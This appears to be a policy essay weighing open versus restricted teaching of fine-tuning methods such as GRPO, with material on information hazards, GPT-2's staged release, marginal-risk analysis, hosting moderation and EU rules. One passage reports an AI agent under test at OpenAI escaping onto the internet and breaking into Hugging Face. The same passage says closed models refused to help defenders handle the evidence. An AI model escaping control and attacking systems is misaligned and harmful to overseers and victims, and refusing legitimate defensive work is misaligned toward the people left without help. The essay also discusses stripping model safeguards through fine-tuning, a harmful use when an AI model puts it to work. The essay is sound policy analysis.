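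They also expected groups with few resources to use supervised fine-tuning, because the RL methods they considered were complex and needed expensive data. That was a reason to worry less about RL courses than about lessons on simpler methods, but it is weaker now that GRPO and hosted services have made RL easier.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that useful data for adding dangerous abilities may be hard to find, that some of the necessary skill may not be written down anywhere, and that better defenses might reduce total harm even if attacks became more frequent. They judged that the models of 2023 did not seem to help with chemical attacks and wrote that the hazards had "not yet materialized". That judgment is out of date because today's models are far more capable, but the paper still describes only a mechanism and the direction of its effect, without estimating Δp.

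### When the knowledge is already public

Limiting fine-tuning lessons could still reduce harm even though they are already all over the internet. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) explains why spreading public knowledge further can be harmful. It distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable person can develop alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent possibility, even one already in print. Attackers have countless options to search through, so pointing them to the best one saves them much of that work.

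A lecture that advertises how easily a model's refusals can be removed could add to the danger even if every fact in it were already known, because it draws attention to a harmful use of fine-tuning. A lesson on using GRPO to improve a model's arithmetic doesn't do this.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the risk of sharing easily discovered information depends on the likely attackers. If they are few and highly skilled, people can share it widely, because the attackers probably have it already. If they are numerous and unskilled, publicizing it is risky, because many of them would never have found it by themselves. This is probably the best answer to the claim that open teaching changes nothing. Anyone who needs an introductory course is not an expert, and courses exist because most people learn faster with them.

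But the same authors consider information highly hazardous only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available, and general courses may not add that much. They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle whose hardest-to-find pieces are the most hazardous to publish. If suitable data is the hardest piece to find in malicious fine-tuning, as Chan and colleagues suspect for some fields, publishing a dangerous dataset would be worse than teaching the training method.

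Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating it. But one of their cases shows caution going wrong. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, their findings contradicted the original report, including its claim about antitoxins. Secrecy had delayed the research that showed the danger was smaller than it seemed.

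Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, and notes that past restrictions have often served special interests. Both sides of the debate over fine-tuning instruction have such interests. Companies that sell computing time profit when more people learn to fine-tune, while companies that keep their models private might profit when fewer do.

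### The least cautious publisher

Suppose that a particular lesson really would do more harm than good, and that most people who could publish it realize this. It may well appear anyway. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze situations in which any one member of a group can act for everyone. Their model has *N* well-meaning people, each of whom estimates the value of an action. The true value is *V*, and each estimate contains a random error. A person acts if the estimate comes out positive. When *V* is negative, the probability that at least one person acts is

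$$P = 1 - F(-V)^N$$

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*.

If a lesson's true value is −1 and publishers' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single publisher would wrongly judge the lesson beneficial 16% of the time. The chance that at least one publisher makes this mistake rises to 58% with five publishers and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the lesson is published whenever the most optimistic publisher judges it beneficial.

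Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. By the late 1970s, probably four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

Fine-tuning has many more potential publishers than the hydrogen bomb had. These publishers read the same debates, so their errors are not independent and the formula overstates the probability that someone will publish. Even so, restraint by every leading university and company would fail if one capable hobbyist disagreed and published. But the model is not evidence that a lesson is harmful. If the lesson is beneficial, having many independent publishers is an advantage, because one of them will probably publish it.

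The proposed remedy is for people in this position to act less readily than their own judgment suggests. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote, defer to an existing institution or require a larger expected benefit before going ahead. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

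*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, points out that they concede that dissenters who ignored their peers have historically often done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that dissent was especially valuable when scholars deferred too much to authority. They think scientists now need less encouragement to act alone because modern science rewards originality. That seems plausible for AI, where researchers and companies gain a reputation by publishing first.

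### GPT-2 and the value of delay

AI developers have held back technical material before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model, its training data and its training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

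OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit who did so first and to give people time to discuss the consequences.

The first test came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich with no funding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy announced a plan to release a copy of GPT-2 on July 1 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy then decided against it because, as the follow-up post *Addendum* explains, even an imperfect copy might give someone a shortcut to a better model. By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6 month follow up*, more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a full-size version. Two other teams had adopted staged release for their own models.

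Later that month, two master's students at Brown University did release one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models and that the training would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, which it wasn't, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. The students also published a substitute for the withheld training data. People were still downloading the substitute almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

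Supporters of restriction can answer that even a temporary barrier is worth having. During the six months before the public had a full-size copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's partners studied how people respond to machine-written text and how extremists might exploit the model. One group showed that it could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The delay produced useful research, but nobody can tell whether it prevented any harm.

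Chan and colleagues give a more ambitious estimate of what delay could achieve. If training GPT-4 from scratch cost $100 million and the cost halved every nine months, it would fall to $1,000 in about twelve years. In the meantime, society could develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs or strengthen liability law. GPT-2's history suggests a shorter wait. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the cost of training a comparable model at around $20, down from the students' $50,000. These are rough figures from different people, but they imply that the cost halved about every five months. At that rate, the twelve years would become roughly seven.

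Delay also requires keeping the information secret. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the parameters, but the parameters leaked after 12 days (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for restricting fine-tuning instruction. OpenAI withheld the full model, data and code but published a technical paper about the method, so people could still teach it. The full model was also new, whereas textbooks and free courses on fine-tuning are already public. Delaying publication makes more sense for a newly discovered way of removing safeguards, at least if developers can use the time to fix the weakness.

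### Forms of restriction

Under the mildest restriction, teachers voluntarily leave out directions for using fine-tuning to remove safeguards and avoid publicizing that use. The course loses very little, so supporters need only show that such directions would help some attackers who could not easily find them elsewhere, not that a catastrophe is likely. But the course still teaches the general method, and the restriction fails as soon as one less cautious teacher publishes the missing directions.

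Publishers could address that weakness by agreeing on a common rule, under which course platforms, conferences and websites that host code might all screen or delay the same kinds of material. A group of scientific journals introduced similar screening in the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers. A common rule requires the same evidence of harm that omission does, and the participating publishers must also control most of the audience. Journals have some power over scientists who need publications for their careers, but a hobbyist can post instructions on a personal website without anyone's approval.

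Vetted enrolment would require students to prove their identity, and perhaps a legitimate purpose, before they could see advanced material. Lewis and colleagues mention checking who accesses hazardous information as a compromise between openness and secrecy. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access to new models, and a similar body could in principle approve students. Vetting depends much more on the premise about instruction, because it helps only if the course makes a real difference to attackers and they couldn't learn as well from an open textbook or an AI assistant. Reviewers must also be able to recognize the few dangerous applicants.

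Legal control, such as a license to teach certain methods or a ban on publishing them, is justified only if all five premises hold fully. It would also burden students who adapt models to minority languages or study their safety, so the expected harm from misuse would have to outweigh a much larger loss. Because nobody can recall a released model, lawmakers have a reason to act before an attack, but the restriction would also have to last as long as the model remained useful.

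A national law would face the unilateralist's curse again, this time among countries. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to their own country's rules, the country with the most favorable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it. Lessons also cross borders easily. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has since become wary of giving governments power on the basis of a confident forecast of risk. In a passage that *GPT2 Five Years On* reproduces, Clark writes that "Policy is a ratchet" and warns that governments rarely give such power back.

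## The case for teaching fine-tuning openly

Clark's warning that governments rarely give power back is one reason not to regulate the teaching of fine-tuning. Supporters of open teaching also regard fine-tuning as a general skill that is already public. They expect nearly all learners to have lawful aims, and think a restriction would burden those learners more than it would hinder a determined attacker. Some also fear that only a few companies will know how to adapt AI models and everyone else will depend on them. Both sides draw on the wider debate over open-weight models.

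### A general and public skill

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and inspections, and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and its core techniques are well known. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI also has many more uses than nuclear technology. Fine-tuning has many uses too, and a government that restricted the method would restrict all of them.

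A rough figure supports the claim that most uses are lawful. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face and identified 11,598, less than 1.7%, as uncensored. The figure counts published models rather than people, and it misses models kept private. An uncensored model can also have a lawful use, such as writing crime fiction. The figure suggests that a restriction would mostly burden lawful users, though it can't show that open teaching is safe.

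Kapoor and Narayanan think a government needs a stronger justification when it acts on harms it only anticipates, when it restricts people who are not responsible for those harms, and when it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on RL courses would meet the first two conditions even if a legislature passed it. Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking came to rely on encryption. The comparison is limited, though, because fine-tuning does not automatically protect the people who use it, which is mainly what encryption does.

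The main weakness of this argument is that it covers only determined attackers, who can learn fine-tuning from an old copy of a course or an AI assistant. A restriction might still stop some of the unskilled people Lewis and colleagues worried about.

### What people do with fine-tuning

The benefits are clearest for languages. Chan and colleagues worry about misuse, but they observed that a central developer can't realistically supply a separate model for each of hundreds of languages. Groups of volunteers can adapt an open-weight model to their own language.

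In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, two researchers, Attia and Fikri (2026), used GRPO to improve translation from English into six languages, including some with very little translated text. They gave the model no human translations to learn from. Instead, the model translated an English sentence into a language such as Wolof and then back into English, and training rewarded the model when the result resembled the original. They used 6,000 English sentences and models with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. On a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, the smaller model's score rose from 24.4 to 28.1 for Central Aymara, a language of the Andes, and from 18.0 to 22.5 for Dyula, a West African language. These scores are still low, and an older method did better for Russian and Bhojpuri.

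A similar project shows why the choice of training method matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, adapted a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to Tibetan. Supervised fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset tends to weaken a model's existing abilities, so the team used 5,000 supervised examples only to get the model writing in the right script, then switched to GRPO. Their grader compared the meaning of each answer with a reference text, and a second check withheld part of the reward if the model mixed languages. After training on translation, the GRPO-trained model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test than one trained by supervised fine-tuning alone. Other language models also rated its Tibetan headlines better, although ratings from Tibetan readers would have been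 stronger evidence.

Such projects can easily fail. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), RL improved translation into Swahili and Basque by about three points each, but the Tibetan model collapsed to a score below 2 when trained for the full schedule. The rewards within each group had become nearly identical, so GRPO had nothing useful to learn from. Someone who has taken a good course would know to watch for this and stop training early.

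Similarly, *RARL* (2025) applied GRPO to a medical model that handles images and text, partly because the method needs less computing power.

Researchers outside the large companies also need fine-tuning to study how models behave. Chan and colleagues cite the "reversal curse", which researchers discovered when models they had fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" could not infer "B is A". *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned open-weight models that requires no further training. The researchers tested it on fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face. Their main study covered 14 small models, including the originals for comparison. Without these published models, they would have had to fine-tune their own.

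Safety work on open-weight models can benefit closed models too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies with proprietary models often adopt safety practices that others developed on open-weight ones. But the report also says that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards, so examples of safety benefits alone can't show that defenders gain more than attackers.

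Fine-tuning can let a small firm adapt a model to its work while keeping customer records on its own computers. It can also save money. Replit, which builds software tools on other developers' models, said that cheap Chinese open-weight models could put welcome pressure on prices (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the evidence for languages, since much of it comes from companies describing their own plans.

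Public scrutiny of AI models depends partly on people who know how to fine-tune them. An auditor can look for bias or hidden failures by running a downloaded model, but finding out what someone could turn the model into requires changing it. An agency or newspaper without anyone who can do that must rely on the developer's own tests.

### Marginal risk, step by step

These benefits would not justify a course that made serious harm much easier. The most useful method for judging this comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps. They wrote it for models, but it works for an ordinary RL course as well:

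1. Identify the threat and the people behind it. "Misuse of AI" is too vague. Suppose that a fraudster with some programming experience wants an open-weight model to write more convincing scam emails.
2. Establish the existing risk. Email scams are much older than language models. Without the course, the fraudster could still read a free textbook, ask an AI assistant or download a model that someone else has already modified.
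3. Establish the existing defenses. Spam filters catch many scam emails whether a person or a model wrote them, banks can block suspicious payments, and fraud is a crime.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The best evidence would come from comparing people who took the course with similar people who used only the other sources. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a fine-tuning course.
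5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Companies that make spam filters can use fine-tuning to build better detectors, though small organizations may be slow to install them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that the other sources remain available and that filters can cope with better-written messages.

The course probably adds little to email fraud. How much it would add to a chemical attack is less clear. A general course doesn't supply the specialized data or the expert grader, but defenses against such an attack are harder to improve, and step 4 would still lack direct evidence.

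Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded only that those six studies hadn't shown an increase in risk, not that the risk was low in every case. Supporters of open teaching should be equally careful not to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

The framework does not always favor openness. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. That finding needs revisiting because models have become much better at this. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people. They supported action against distributing models tailored to making such images, because image models that can run on a phone were already too widespread to withdraw. The equivalent for teaching would be action against material made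 specifically for abuse.

The framework's acknowledged limits are that it cannot weigh benefits against risks or account for dangers nobody has foreseen. It can inform a decision about a course, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### When small additions add up

The most serious objection to this reasoning is that authors can excuse each publication as "already public" even when the publications together do real harm. Suppose a beginner would need 1,000 hours to learn enough for a harmful project, and each new lesson cuts the remaining time by 2%. The first lesson saves 20 hours and later ones save less, so each author can fairly say their own lesson makes little difference, but after 50 lessons the beginner needs only 364 hours. These numbers are invented, but the objection would apply to any gradual improvement in public instruction.

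Critics have made this objection to AI companies' safety policies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts measuring a new model's risk against a world without modern AI systems (a pre-AI baseline) with measuring it against a world that includes the riskiest models already available (a post-AI baseline). With a post-AI baseline, each release raises the starting point for the next, so every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases. *Marginal Risk is BS* makes the moral point with the example of a careless biology laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory's conduct would not become acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless.

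Supporters of open teaching can answer within the framework, because Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with situations other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. An analyst could compare all public fine-tuning instruction with a world that had none. The analyst would then also have to count the benefits, including every translation system and safety study that depended on someone learning the skill.

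Lessons also overlap more than models do. A new model may do something no earlier model could, but the fiftieth introduction to GRPO mostly repeats the first. The savings would therefore shrink much faster than in the example, although a clearer explanation or a translation can still reach new people. Even if the courses were harmful in total, removing one would achieve little while the other 49 remained. If the total harm were large, that would be a reason for a common rule across the field, or for strengthening society's defenses against attacks regardless of how the attackers learned their skills, which is the approach Kapoor and Narayanan prefer.

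The argument that the information is already public is a good defense of general courses that repeat familiar material. It does not justify publishing a new and easier way to remove safeguards, since that method was not public before. It also does not show how large the total effect of open instruction is.

### The open letter of July 2026

The largest recent defense of openness was about open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models. Twenty-five companies and organizations published Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on July 24. Its signatories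 also included Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Hugging Face.

The signatories argued that open-weight models widen access to AI, increase competition and give customers more control. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed "premature restrictions on open models" and argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They also asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tools.

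The letter discusses distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. The signatories wanted the government to address unlawful copying of closed models through targeted measures, and opposed "sweeping restrictions" on methods that help the field advance. The letter does not mention courses or teaching, but someone who accepts its argument would probably also oppose broad limits on fine-tuning lessons.

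Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed at first, and that these leaders in closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google soon signed too. Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 companies and organizations had signed.

Forlini thinks some of the concern is genuine but sees a business interest behind every position. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Replit gets cheaper, customizable models. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Several signatories also teach fine-tuning or document it for their customers. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes AMD, which co-produced the DeepLearning.AI course, and Interconnects AI, Lambert's publication. A long list of signatures is therefore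 poor evidence about risk, although the signatories' arguments could still be right.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so has an interest in the debate, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of it in a response the company published, and he opposed a ban on open-weight models. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the publicity suggested, and neither proposed controlling what people may learn.

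### The danger of concentrated expertise

The signatories also warned that a few closed models would give a few providers control of critical technology. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this "digital feudalism", an economy in which small businesses and public agencies must "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

Part of the danger is political. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, even when millions of people with different values use it. People who can fine-tune an open-weight model can make a different choice. Chan and colleagues worry that wealthy companies and states could use AI to shape public opinion, and suggest that civil society groups could fine-tune their own models to fact-check the media.

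Dependence on a few models is also a technical weakness. The Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws caused widespread security problems because so many computers used chips designed by Intel and ARM. A flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect every product built on it.

Restricting public courses would probably make this concentration worse. Large AI companies can train their own staff and would lose little, while universities, charities and small firms would find it harder to catch up. Even people who worry about misuse therefore have some reason to take the argument from power seriously.

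Still, expertise is only one source of power. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing. Only a few firms may be able to afford to train the strongest models, and they can stop sharing them. By 2025 Meta, which had long championed open models, had delayed its largest one and suggested it might keep future systems closed. People who learn fine-tuning from a free course still depend on companies to release models they can adapt.

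## The case for regulating models and services instead of lessons

Students depend on the models that companies release, so a government worried about misuse could regulate those models instead of the lessons. Supporters of this approach can accept that fine-tuning carries risks and still think a course is a poor place to intervene, since the teacher can't tell what students will later do and nearly all of them will do nothing wrong. Someone who wants to cause harm still has to get a model, train it or find a copy that someone else has trained, and then use it. At those stages, a regulator has a model or training job to examine, and often a company to inspect. People campaigning to screen DNA orders make a similar argument.

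Four groups could exercise this kind of control: developers who decide whether to release a model, websites that host modified copies, companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, and people who use a modified model.

### The decision to release a model

A developer can publish a model's parameters, keep them on its own servers, or give copies only to selected researchers. This decision determines what everyone else can fine-tune. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan writes that developers currently make it under their own internal frameworks, without outside oversight or a common standard. Without substantial progress on such standards, Özcan writes, each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

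*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the rules in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and also finds no commonly adopted standard. It proposes tiers of release, in which developers may open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports. For example, a developer might let anyone download a model that does badly at dangerous tasks, but offer a more capable one only through a hosted service.

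A model that refuses every dangerous question in testing may answer the same questions after some further training, so the assessment would have to measure what the model can do without its refusals and how much fine-tuning could add. This makes testing more expensive, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities.

Governments could make the tests compulsory. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recommends mandatory safety testing for models from any country instead of a ban on Chinese ones. Anthropic's proposal is similar. SiliconANGLE reported that Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants to restrict only models that have them. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also describes the proposal as narrower than a ban. Techdirt's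 *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues instead that the company would in effect ban everything that makes these models good.

Who is right depends largely on whether testers can separate dangerous abilities from useful ones. Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether a model is working for the program's owner or for an intruder. A strict limit on that skill could keep the best programming models closed, and a loose one might restrict almost nothing.

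Restricting the release of open-weight models could also hurt defenders. In 2026 an AI agent under test at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model to help contain the attack, because the leading American closed models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence. One incident doesn't show whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more, but a release rule would need to provide for such cases.

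The easiest way to evade a release rule is to use a model released abroad. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. If the United States restrained only its own developers, people who wanted to remove a model's safeguards could start with a Chinese one. Hedlin therefore wants the US government to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

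### Websites that host modified models

Hosting sites can stop a dangerous model from spreading after someone has made it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, and that many were still there in November. Researchers counted 11,598 uncensored models in 2025, but the two counts probably used different definitions, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't show a decline.

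Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. An archived copy dated April 2025, in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, allows the company to remove content and suspend accounts. It also requires people, before they upload anything, to reduce the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, but that requirement doesn't mention hacking.

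In early October Hugging Face took down a model that its maker had explicitly marketed for offensive cyberattacks. In November the same person still had several other models on the site, advertised as unrestricted or as having no safeguards. One was a modified version of the same original model, available to anyone who accepted certain conditions. Its maker claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people also offered models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left others.

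The word "designed" may explain some of this inconsistency. A model without refusals will help with a crime novel as readily as with a break-in, so a moderator judging what it was designed for has little evidence beyond the maker's description, which the maker can rewrite to get around the rule. A rule based on what a model does in tests would be harder to evade, though someone would have to pay to test thousands of models.

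Removing every model without safeguards would be simpler but would also affect lawful users. Mishcon de Reya lists authorized security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models, and testers may need a model that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks. A researcher whose work helped make refusals removable told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees that as different from distributing the resulting models to everyone. Takedowns can help keep those models from people who couldn't make their own, whereas a rule on lessons wouldn't apply to finished models.

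Moderation also depends on someone noticing the model. Under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model opens a public discussion. Outsiders can then see the complaint, but the discussion can also lead people to the model, a risk Bostrom called an attention hazard.

When one site deletes image models, users can upload them to another. In 2025 the hosting site Civitai changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* then found that users had uploaded deleted models to Hugging Face. If the two figures are comparable, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there, and others may have gone elsewhere. The deletions may have reduced access considerably without ending it. More than a year later, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people,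 report finds* (Stan, 2026) described a European watchdog's tests of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven would undress a woman when plainly asked. The watchdog also found that only 3% had any moderation.

### Companies that sell fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers runs the training on its own computers, so it can refuse a job or withhold the result. It can check who the customer is, what the job contains and how the finished model behaves.

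OpenAI has asked organizations to verify their identity with a government-issued document for some of its more advanced services. This discourages people who don't want investigators to trace them, and makes it harder for someone the company has banned to return under a new name. But the company learns little from this about what the customer intends to do, and a criminal can borrow an identity or use one with no record of wrongdoing.

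OpenAI and Microsoft also screen the training data. According to Microsoft's documentation, a job fails if the data contains violent, hateful or other harmful material above a set severity level. This works better for supervised fine-tuning than for RL, because a screener can read the example answers in a supervised file, whereas an RL file may contain only questions. For RL, the company also has to examine the grader, which is difficult if it is custom code or a second language model with long scoring instructions.

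Testing the finished model avoids some of this difficulty, because it can reveal harmful behavior regardless of how the model acquired it. OpenAI's developer documentation describes testing a model in 13 categories of harm after fine-tuning and blocking its use if it gives too many bad answers in any category. Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the new model and withholds it if harmful replies are too frequent. But these tests can detect only the kinds of behavior they cover, so a model that has become much better at one specialized and dangerous task might still answer ordinary safety questions politely.

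The checks are most useful while the model stays on the company's servers, where the company can watch how customers use it and shut it off. If customers can download the fine-tuned model, as Thinking Machines Lab planned for Tinker, the company has to find any problem before it hands the model over. After that, customers can fine-tune it again on their own computers. The shift towards services for open-weight models therefore weakens these checks.

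Customers can also choose a less careful company. In September 2026, heise online (2026) reported that a start-up was selling models after removing their refusals, a business that helps security teams but creates new risks of misuse. Voluntary screening can't work when a seller offers what other companies screen for. A law could require the same checks from every service, but someone could still rent an ordinary cloud computer and run the training code privately. The cloud company would see heavy processor use but wouldn't normally read the training data.

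### People who use modified models

Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not the offender used a fine-tuned model. Police, courts and regulators can therefore act against a harmful use without deciding whether the person should have been allowed to learn the method. The Atlantic Council, arguing against a ban on Chinese open models, puts the principle as "Regulate conduct, not code". But most of this enforcement comes after the harm. It may deter a business that wants to keep operating, but it will do less to deter someone who plans a catastrophic attack and doesn't expect to face a court.

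The EU's AI Act also imposes duties before anything goes wrong. A "provider", the company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

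Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it documents its own training data and changes rather than the model's whole history.

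DeepSeek's mathematics experiment shows how high this threshold is. The RL stage used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, or 9.2 million answers. Suppose that the answers averaged 500 word fragments and that the run went through the questions once, which gives 4.6 billion fragments. By a common rule of thumb, generating a fragment takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. For a model with seven billion parameters, the total is

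$$4.6 \times 10^{9} \times 7 \times 10^{9} \times 8 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², so the run would use less than 1% of the lower substitute threshold. A student's exercise on a small model would use far less.

The threshold therefore exempts nearly all students and small firms, which is sensible if the aim is to spare them paperwork. But it measures how much computing a modification used, not what the modification did. Reversing a grader takes no extra computing, and a run that makes a model dangerous can be as small as one that teaches it Welsh. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission can revise the figure, but a threshold low enough to cover most harmful modifications would also cover most harmless ones.

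Another part of the Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. A company that adapts a general AI system to sort job applicants, for example, can become the provider of a "high-risk" system regardless of how little computing it used. This suits businesses that offer a product openly, but it does much less about someone who modifies a model at home and tells nobody. That person is unlikely to file documentation, and the Act's duties for users exclude personal, non-professional activity.

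### Once the weights are public

Critics can object that regulating models and services comes too late. Strong open-weight models are already on many computers, so a person with a copy, suitable hardware and enough skill can fine-tune it without going through the developer, a hosting site or a fine-tuning company. Licenses don't solve the problem either, because the conditions some developers attach to their models can be hard to enforce, as the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted.

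A ban on open weights would be the most forceful response. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, the ability of a country or organization to control the technology it relies on. In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. According to Forlini, the aims were to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and preserve the American lead in AI.

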